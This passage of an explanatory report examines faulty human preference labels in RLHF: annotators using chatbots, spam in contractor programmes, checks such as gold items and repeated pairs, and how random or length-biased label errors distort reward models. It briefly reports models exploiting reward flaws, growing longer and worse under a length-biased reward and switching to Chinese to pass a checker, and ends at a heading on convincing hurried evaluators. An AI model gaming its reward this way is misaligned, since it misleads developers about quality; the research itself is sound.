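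These figures are for writing summaries in 2023, and the rate for preference pairs could be quite different. A chatbot saves several minutes of writing on a summary, but a preference label takes only a click, so there it saves only reading time. Annotators should be more tempted to use one when the answers are long or when they also have to write a critique. Chatbots have also become much better and more familiar since 2023, which probably makes people more willing to rely on them.

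More recent reports show that the practice continues, but do not give a rate. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that multiple contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had been dismissed for using AI. IBTimes Australia adds that two of the three contractors interviewed about OpenAI projects knew of such dismissals. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, a great many had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The number of dismissals depends on both how many people use chatbots and how hard a company looks, so it does not give an error rate.

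HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") retells interviews from New Scientist that show how annotators can start relying on chatbots. A worker called "Carol" first used one to check that her work followed the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

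Majority votes can become much less useful when annotators let chatbots choose their labels. If a third of annotators submit whatever the same chatbot chooses, and three randomly chosen annotators label each pair, at least two of the three votes will come from the chatbot on about 26% of pairs. It might not help much if annotators use different chatbots. In the study by Wu and Aji, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.51, but neither model's kappa with the crowdworkers or the experts exceeded 0.14.

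### The "Bulba Experts" documents

In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that produced training data for Google. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 it received large amounts of spam, which the documents define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

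Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team, where they spammed every task. Some of these people were probably not satisficing in Krosnick's sense, because a person who submits gibberish is only trying to collect the money before anyone checks the work, not to give an acceptable answer.

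Scale's spokesperson, named as Joe Osborne in the blog post *AI Management* (2025), said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents include instructions for finding spam, which partly supports this claim, but they do not show how well the safeguards worked. Inc. asked whether bad data had reached Google, but did not establish that any had.

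A contractor listed as a cheat may not have cheated. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports, citing Business Insider, that Scale spreadsheets labelled some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". According to Landymore, Scale's memos also called for removing or refusing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have excluded careful workers along with spammers.

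### When a shortcut is reasonable

Taking shortcuts can be a sensible response to the terms of an annotator's job. At $1.25 a label, someone who spends 8.2 minutes on each pair earns about $9 an hour, while someone who picks the longer answer after a minute earns $75. The second person would still earn slightly more if the vendor refused to pay for seven out of every eight labels. "Alice", another worker interviewed by New Scientist, feels no guilt about using ChatGPT. She argues that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts, instead of paying starvation wages and ending projects without warning.

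Her argument is a better explanation of the behaviour than an excuse for it, because a company that pays for a human judgment and receives ChatGPT's has been misled. But it suggests that dismissing annotators will not solve the problem if their replacements face the same pay and the same pair of responses.

Using a chatbot does not always lower the quality of the work, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating it as cheating in every case. Summaries that their detector classed as machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it classed as human. The summaries classed as machine-written were also much more alike, which matters if the purpose is to learn how people differ. Where a question has a right answer, annotators who use a good chatbot might give a developer more accurate labels, but the developer could get the same labels more cheaply by running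 the chatbot itself.

Surface cues can be informative too. The experts in Wu and Aji's study were better at noticing factual errors, and they also rated the long version above the short one in all six cases. A longer answer often contains more useful detail, and the judges had been asked to consider detail. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, so they were not simply rewarding word count. Confidence was a worse guide in that study. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones, though with so few answers this difference could be due to chance.

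How well a cue such as length works depends on the pair of answers. The longer answer is often the better choice when both are correct, but not when its extra 50 words recommend drinking ten cups of coffee a day. An annotator who goes by length cannot tell which kind of pair they are looking at.

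## How can faulty labels be found without an answer key?

Laboratories use annotators because they don't already know which answer in each pair is better, so they have to look for faulty labels indirectly, by comparing labels with one another or by examining how annotators produced them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out three kinds of reliability that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished. Labels are stable if the same person gives them again later, which laboratories can test by repeating items. Labels are reproducible if other people give them too, which laboratories can test by giving the same items to several people. Labels are accurate if they match a standard, which laboratories can test by mixing in gold items. Laboratories can also look for signs that an annotator has skipped the work.

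| Check | What the laboratory does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping labels | Gives a pair to several annotators | Random errors, differing standards | Mistakes that everyone shares |
| Repeated items | Shows an annotator the same pair again later | Guessing, unsettled judgments | Any habit the annotator applies every time |
| Gold items | Mixes in pairs with settled labels | Errors of any kind that the gold items cover | Errors on other kinds of pairs |
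| Attention checks | Adds items that anyone who reads them will get right | Not reading at all | Skimming |
| Time per task | Records how long each label took | Labels given too fast for reading | Slow guessing, use of a chatbot |
| Runs of identical labels | Counts how often the same label comes several times in a row | Always clicking the same side | Random clicking, choosing by length |
| Written justifications | Asks for the reason for a choice | Not having read the answers | Reasons made up afterwards |

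### Three causes and one agreement figure

Suppose three groups of annotators label pairs of answers in which one answer is better under the laboratory's guidelines. The first group is careless, and each member errs at random on 40% of items. By the formula given earlier, two of these annotators agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. An annotator in this group who sees a pair again also has a 52% chance of repeating their own label, which is their test-retest consistency.

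In the second group, 60% of annotators read the criterion one way and 40% read it another way, and the two readings favour different answers on every pair. Two annotators again agree 52% of the time, but each gives the same label on every repeat. The third group always picks the longer answer, although the shorter one is better in half the pairs.

| Group | Agreement | Test-retest consistency | Gold items passed |
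|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors on 40% of items | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| Two readings, split 60 to 40 | 52% | 100% | 60% on average |
| Everyone picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A laboratory that knows only that agreement is 52% cannot tell whether its annotators are guessing or hold firm but opposing views. Ranking the groups by agreement would put the third group first, even though it has the fewest correct labels.

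If the gold labels follow the majority's reading, the average score on gold items doesn't separate the careless group from the divided group either, but individual scores do. Careless annotators each pass about 60% of the gold items, whereas in the divided group 60% of the annotators pass all of them and the rest pass none.

Real annotators' labels have a mix of these causes. The same person may hold a firm view on medical questions, guess on programming ones and pick whichever poem is longer, so actual figures will fall between the rows of the table.

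### Comparing annotators two at a time

When several annotators label the same items, the laboratory can learn more by comparing each pair of annotators separately. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators marked whether texts stigmatised mental illness. When a new annotator joined in the third round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer's agreement with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

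The researchers might have concluded from the overall figure alone that the guidelines confused everybody. The comparison showed where the disagreement was but not who was right, because two people who have worked together for two rounds may share a narrow idea of stigma that a newcomer doesn't.

A developer can also report how stable the combined label is, which differs from how often annotators agree. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion labels for text in 28 languages, measures stability by splitting each item's labels into two random halves and counting how often both halves give the same result. Combined labels become more stable as more people contribute, even if any two people agree no more often than before.

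In the first two groups above, two individual annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs. Majority votes from two separate panels of 25 annotators would match on about 74% of pairs, and votes from two panels of 101 would match on about 96%. The larger panel's vote is nearly always the correct answer in the careless group, but in the divided group it is only the view of the larger side.

### Asking the same person twice

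Few researchers have annotators label the same item twice to check their consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 papers reporting test-retest consistency among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. One of their interviewees, who had managed annotation projects, had never heard of anyone repeating items.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a recent exception. Annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. For similarity of meaning, agreement between annotators was low, at 0.33 on a chance-corrected measure. But every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Random clicking would put a repeated rating that close only 52% of the time, so these annotators look much more like the divided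 group than the careless one.

When a preference pair is repeated to check an annotator's consistency, reversing the order of the answers is important. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will pick a different answer every time if it is reversed. However, someone who always picks the longer answer will pass the check in either order.

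The delay before the repeat also affects the result, because annotators may remember what they clicked if it comes too soon. Harvey and colleagues found no agreed rule for how long to wait. Even after a long delay, the test can make annotators look more consistent than they are. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), in which one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, reports consistency of over 99% on phrases that recurred weeks or months later. It treats this as an upper limit, since phrases that recur word for word are the easiest to label the same way.

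In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is plenty to tell the first two groups apart, because an annotator with 52% consistency would match their earlier label on all 20 repeats only about twice in a million attempts. It is too few for finer distinctions, since someone whose true consistency is 80% will match on at least 18 of 20 repeats about a fifth of the time, and so could be mistaken for someone at 90%.

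Repeats also add work, which can make annotators more tired and careless, and they don't expose people who hand the task to a chatbot. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had a human and GPT-4o each label the same news articles twice. Corrected for chance, the human's consistency was about 0.80 and the model's 0.93. A laboratory that rewarded consistency alone could therefore end up favouring annotators who use a chatbot.

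### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a person who gives the same item different labels may have had no preference to report. They looked for repeats in two public datasets in which people scored text instead of choosing between two answers.

The first was PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, and sorted these cases into four types.

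| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but must enter a score | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The score reflects confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
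| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that hasn't settled yet | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered nearly at random when surveyed on the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such responses from training or give them less weight. But they think constructed preferences contain some information, because a person who finds the Kanye answer balanced one day and evasive the next is responding to real features of it both times.

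The four types are useful categories, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. There are only 44 cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues chose them because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this was almost inevitable because they used the type of content to help decide the category.

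PRISM's design could also explain the greeting's different scores, because participants saw up to four answers to their first message at once. A person might have given the greeting 10 when the other models were friendlier and 100 when it was the best of the four. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants and acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores. Someone whose scores vary like this might still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side.

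Carelessness is the simplest explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases, and that they vary with wording and content, which inattention alone would not explain. This argument is reasonable, but they give no separate figures for the annotators who passed. People can also pay attention during a check and lose focus when rating something dull, such as a greeting.

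### Do inconsistent annotators change the majority label?

Ghafouri and colleagues used the second dataset to test whether inconsistency affects combined labels. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of nearly identical prompts. On three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

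A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and many raters may have disagreed. The two reactor prompts averaged scores of about 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have affected the raters as a group.

To study combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues scored each annotator's inconsistency by dividing how much that person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by how much they varied among random prompts. They then drew five annotators at a time and labelled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

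The details in the paper's appendix do not match that figure. The label flips for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators vote, and for another 11 when only the less consistent half vote. The total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%, may be the source of the published number, though the paper doesn't explain it. Removing the inconsistent annotators also removes half of all annotators, and the paper doesn't compare this with removing a random half. Some labels would flip then too, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

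The inconsistency score is also flawed because prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. Suppose one annotator rates five self-harm prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each is, and another rates all five at 90. If both use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second annotator gets the better consistency score for making fewer distinctions. This could also help explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take that gap as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

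The more modest finding, that some people give very different scores to identical text, is better supported. A dataset with one rating per item cannot show when this has happened. The 18.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many labels would change in ordinary preference data.

### Gold items and attention checks

Gold items are the only check in the table that would expose the group that always picks the longer answer, but only if the laboratory includes enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If the longer answer is right in 80% of the gold items, a person who picks by length without reading scores 80%. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said from experience that gold labels systematically fail to catch mistakes when they do not represent the concept being measured.

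Somebody also has to decide the gold labels. This is easy when one answer contains a false date, but harder for the two answers about reheating rice, where 40% of annotators preferred the longer one for good reasons. If the laboratory made that pair a gold item, it would record those annotators as careless. A low score on gold items is therefore most informative when an annotator would accept the gold labels after seeing the explanation.

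Attention checks avoid this difficulty by using items that leave no room for opinion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, which anyone reading them should rate as identical. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong prompt, which serve the same purpose.

Someone clicking at random between two answers has a 50% chance of passing one check of this sort and about a 3% chance of passing five. But a chatbot would pass all five, and so would an annotator who only glanced at each answer, because a glance is enough to see that one is about the wrong subject. Passing therefore shows little about whether the annotator would notice a wrong drug dose in the last paragraph.

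### Time and runs of identical labels

Vendors can check timing without adding any items, since their software usually records it already. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, so a label submitted after 30 seconds cannot come from a full reading of both. A longer time doesn't prove that the annotator read them, because an annotator may leave the page open while doing something else, and one who consults a chatbot may take longer than one who reads. People also speed up as they learn a task, as the Setswana annotators did, so the laboratory should compare an annotator's times with how long the answers take to read, not with the annotator's times on the first day.

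Runs of identical labels, which grew longer in the Setswana project, need a similar baseline. If the software puts the better answer on the left or right at random, a careful annotator will still choose the same side ten or more times in a row about once in every 1,000 pairs. A vendor that flagged everyone with such a run would wrongly flag more than half of the careful annotators who had labelled 1,000 pairs. Very long runs are strong evidence of clicking without reading, but finding none proves little, because annotators who click at random or choose by length don't produce them either when the sides are random.

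### Reasons for choices that nobody made

The last check is to ask annotators why they chose an answer. This can fail because people sometimes explain choices they didn't make, although a specific reason seems hard to fake without some knowledge of the text. Wenbin Wu tested this check in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), using a method called choice blindness. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

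Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. For half of the pairs, a second page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a justification. On four pairs per person, that page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

In only 18 of the 200 justifications for switched answers did participants object that the answer shown was not the one they had picked. The other 182, or 91%, did not mention the switch. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

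Few cases were as clear as this. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the switch | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the answer on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Describes the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

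The 91% is therefore the share who did not object, which is larger than the share who were fooled. Over a third of the justifications fit the original choice, so those participants may have written from memory without looking closely at the page. Nine people never objected during the task but described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed it was a software fault and carried on. Some switches may also have been hard to see, because Wu excluded only pairs whose answers differed by about a tenth of their text or less.

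The participants made their choices with both answers in view, before any switch, so the experiment does not show that those choices were wrong either. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close and that the existing labels would make poor gold items.

The results cast doubt on the idea that a good reason confirms a choice. Justifications for switched answers were as long as those for unswitched ones and took as long to write, so a reviewer could not have used length or writing time to tell them apart. A person who clicked the wrong answer by accident could presumably defend it just as fluently. Written reasons are better evidence that the writer has read the text, because 111 of the 200 justifications referred to something specific in one of the two answers.

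Laboratories that require reasons could make them more useful by keeping both answers on the screen and asking for the reason before the choice. They could also hide the label and have a reviewer guess from the reason which answer the annotator picked. If the reviewer can't guess, the reason is too vague to support the label, as in 71 of Wu's 200 cases. If the reviewer guesses the other answer, the laboratory has found a pair to label again.

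## What do faulty labels do to the reward model and the trained model?

No set of checks catches every faulty label, so every reward model is trained on some. How much harm they do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors make the reward model's rankings less certain, but a laboratory can make up for them with more data. If the errors favour one kind of answer, the reward model learns to favour it too, and more data doesn't help.

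### When labels flip at random

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B with probability P, and a fraction p of all labels then flip, whatever the answers contain. A label ends up favouring A if the careful choice was A and did not flip, or if it was B and did:

observed share for A = (1 − p)P + p(1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p)P

If P is 80% and the flip rate is 20%, A wins 68% of the labels. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened to the preference:

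observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2p)(P − 1/2)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, every preference moves 40% of the way toward an even split. The answer that careful annotators prefer still gets most of the labels as long as the flip rate is below 50%. At 50% every pair looks like a tie, and above 50% the order reverses.

A weaker preference is harder to tell from chance. To recover P, a laboratory has to divide the observed distance from one half by 1 − 2p, which also magnifies the sampling error. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, the laboratory needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels for the same precision.

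| Flip rate | Distance from an even split that remains | Labels needed | What 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 64,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 4,000 |

These multiples apply to close pairs. If careful annotators would choose A 90% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels raises the number of labels needed about sixfold, though a laboratory rarely needs much precision on such a clear pair.

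If all errors were random, short timers would often increase the total information collected. Suppose annotators who spend half as long on each pair produce twice as many labels, while their flip rate rises from 10% to 20%. Each label then carries 0.36 times as much information as a clean one, down from 0.64, but two hurried labels together carry 0.72. Rushing would lose information only if the hurried flip rate went above about 22%. A manager could justify a three-minute limit this way, unless hurried annotators all fall back on the same cue.

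### When labels follow length

Suppose 30% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer answer, and the other 70% are correct. The longer answer is better in half the pairs.

| Dataset | Correct where the longer answer is better | Correct where the shorter one is | Correct overall | Labels favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% random flips | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
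| 30% of labels follow length | 100% | 70% | 85% | 65% |

Both datasets have an error rate of 15%, but in the second every error favours the longer answer.

A reward model could still rank all of these pairs correctly, because the shorter answer wins 70% of the labels wherever it is better. That only works because the careful annotators in this example are unanimous. If they would choose the longer answer with probability P, and a fraction f of the labels follow length, the longer answer's share becomes

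f + (1 − f)P

With f at 30%, two equally good answers split 65 to 35 in favour of the longer one, which is equivalent to a 0.62-point bonus for length in the Bradley-Terry formula. The longer answer wins most of the labels whenever P is above 29%, so the majority preference is reversed in every pair where between 50% and 71% of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels would not be expected to reverse the majority preference in any pair.

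### How training enlarges a small bias

Training the language model can make a small bias much bigger. The usual aim is to maximise the average reward score minus β times the model's drift from its starting point (the penalty described earlier). In the optimal model, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and are equally good, a bonus of b points for one makes it exp(b/β) times as likely as the other.

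With β at 0.1, the length bonus of 0.62 would make the longer answer nearly 500 times as likely. Even a slight bias can grow substantially. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, distressed raters raise the comforting answer's share of choices from 50% to 53%, a bonus of 0.12 points. At the same β, the trained model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum these figures assume, and a larger penalty reduces the effect, but developers should expect a bias that is barely visible in the labels to be obvious in the model. Random flips do not produce this effect directly, because with enough data they leave equally good answers with equal scores.

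The model also has to be able to exploit the error. The best evidence comes from automatic checkers, programs that mark answers as right or wrong, rather than from human labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that systematic errors behave much like random noise if the model cannot turn them into reward. In one case, faulty tests for programming tasks let some wrong programs through. This inflated the model's reward, but the inflation did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new tasks did not change. In another case, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

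Length is among the easiest cues to exploit, since a model can add words to any answer. In a 2023 study, Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from votes on the question site Stack Exchange, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

### Experiments with deliberate flips

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how well a language model learns from corrupted preferences. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. A model with 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random. A second model with 11 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers treated its choices as correct.

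The researchers corrupted a controlled share of these choices and trained the smaller model on the result using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the larger model preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before this training.

At flip rates below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, and just under half at 50%. The formula predicts this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% flips removes less than half of a dataset's value, while going from 40% to 45% removes three quarters of what is left.

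Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found that all three did about the same harm at the same rate. They conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not the type. That holds for the types they tested, but none of them favours long, confident or comforting answers, so the conclusion may not extend to shortcut labelling.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each, ranging from 350 million to seven billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their accuracy, and the researchers call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

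The share of accuracy that a reward model keeps understates the damage, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it ends at 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the worst result, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 78.9% of its accuracy on Anthropic's dataset. If it had also started at 70%, it would have ended at 55%.

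Reward models appear robust to faulty labels partly because they have more data than they need. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model needs only 10% to 25% of Anthropic's pairs to reach 95% of its full accuracy. According to the table above, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is worth about as much as a clean one 16% of its size, so the models should have lost about 5% of their accuracy, but they lost between 7% and 21%. The formula therefore gives the right general picture but understates the damage on this dataset. A small project with no spare pairs would presumably lose more accuracy.

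*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result. A reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. A random label on a simple choice between two answers is still right half the time, so 50% random labels would correspond to 25% flipped labels. Scores fell most on harder chat questions and reasoning, and least on safety questions. Systematically shifting the ratings, to imitate annotators who use the scale differently, made little difference. Systematic errors seem to do little harm when they are unrelated to the answers' quality or content.

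### Ten per cent flips and a barely visible loss

The same 2026 paper in which Wu tested choice blindness also reports an experiment on flipped labels. He trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs with different shares of the labels reversed, then tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he left unchanged. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with two billion. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

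| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained without added flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The model changed its ranking of one pair in nine, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because the changes nearly cancelled out. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong, and 5.2% from wrong to right. Few laboratories would investigate a loss that small. Some of the ranking changes would have happened anyway, since two training runs rarely produce identical models.

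The average margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula predicts that margins halve at 25% on close pairs and at a somewhat lower rate on clear pairs. DeBERTa fits that prediction, but Gemma kept more of its margin than predicted, so the details of training seem to matter too. Two models are too few to show whether size made the difference.

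The flips also made the reward model rely more on length, although Wu chose which labels to flip without regard to length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 with 30%. One plausible reason is that noise hides subtle differences in quality before it hides crude cues such as length. If so, careless clicking by some annotators can strengthen a preference for length that came from other annotators.

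### Do errors on close pairs do more harm?

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the second case DeBERTa changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. This would make labelling errors in hurried projects more harmful, since annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

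The result is surprising because, by the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing the labels on clear pairs should do much more damage than reversing them on close ones. If careful annotators split 95 to 5 on a pair, reversing all its labels changes response A's share by 90 points, compared with only ten points if they split 55 to 45.

Wu's result is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Gao and colleagues that noise on close pairs was no worse than uniform noise. Wu reversed every label in his group of close pairs, whereas the earlier study flipped even the closest pairs at most about half the time. Real annotators who find a pair difficult are more likely to guess than to pick the worse answer every time, so the earlier study is the better guide to ordinary mistakes. Wu's design is closer to a case where annotators share a shortcut that consistently leads them to the worse answer. Until someone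 repeats his experiment, it justifies little more than checking close pairs carefully.

### Why "robust to noise" and "signal lost" can both be true

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score. Suppose one answer's true score is two points higher, so careful annotators choose it 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, it gets 73% of them, and a well-fitted reward model scores it only one point higher. The gap is half as large, but the ranking is still right. Shen and colleagues found that their reward models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as they added noise.

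If faulty labels shrink the score gap between the better and worse answer by the same proportion in every close pair, a developer can compensate by scaling up all the scores or reducing the drift penalty. But scaling up the scores also scales up their sampling error. Accuracy therefore holds up as the gap starts to shrink, but drops sharply once the gap reaches a fifth of its original size, because small random variations in training are then enough to put the worse answer ahead.

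The test pairs hide some of the damage too, because they contain wrong labels of their own. If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Anthropic's dataset had an error rate of about 24.5%, by the rough estimate given earlier. At that rate, measured accuracy changes by only about half as much as true accuracy. Wu's losses of 0.9 and 4.5 points would then correspond to true losses of about 1.8 and nearly 9 points.

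Wu then tested whether a corrupted reward model still picks good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64, a procedure called best-of-N. Wu scored the selected answers with the reward model trained without added flips. That model's own selections scored 0.335 points above a random answer, and the gain for the other models shrank to about zero as the flip rate approached 50%.

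The highest score from every reward model rose as the number of candidates grew, even when the model was trained with 50% of its labels flipped. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The rise is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the first, even if the scores are random. But it is a useful warning to developers who track progress by the reward model's own score. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

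### Where real data falls on the curve

Whether a laboratory should worry depends on its flip rate. A dataset keeps 81% of its value when 5% of its labels are flipped, but only 4% when 40% are. Published estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as typical of human annotation, while Gao and colleagues put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. The estimates differ partly because the higher range includes every case in which crowdworkers disagreed with experts, and some of those are differences of opinion.

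*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 39% for Anthropic's data. If 39% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67% when he added no flips. So either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn, which would be worse.

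All of these experiments use artificial label flips to imitate human mistakes. Flipping 10% of labels at random is as likely to mislabel a two-line greeting as a long medical answer, whereas a tired annotator will mostly make mistakes on the medical answer and may favour whichever option sounds more confident. The models are also small. Wu notes that companies typically use reward models with 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, which might tolerate more noise but might also learn subtler shortcuts.

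Nobody appears to have compared a reward model trained on labels from rested annotators with one trained on labels from hurried annotators. Labelling 10,000 pairs both ways would cost only about $30,000 in wages at $15 an hour, using the times assumed earlier of 8.2 minutes for a careful label and 3.6 for a hurried one.

### Learning to convince evaluators who are short of time

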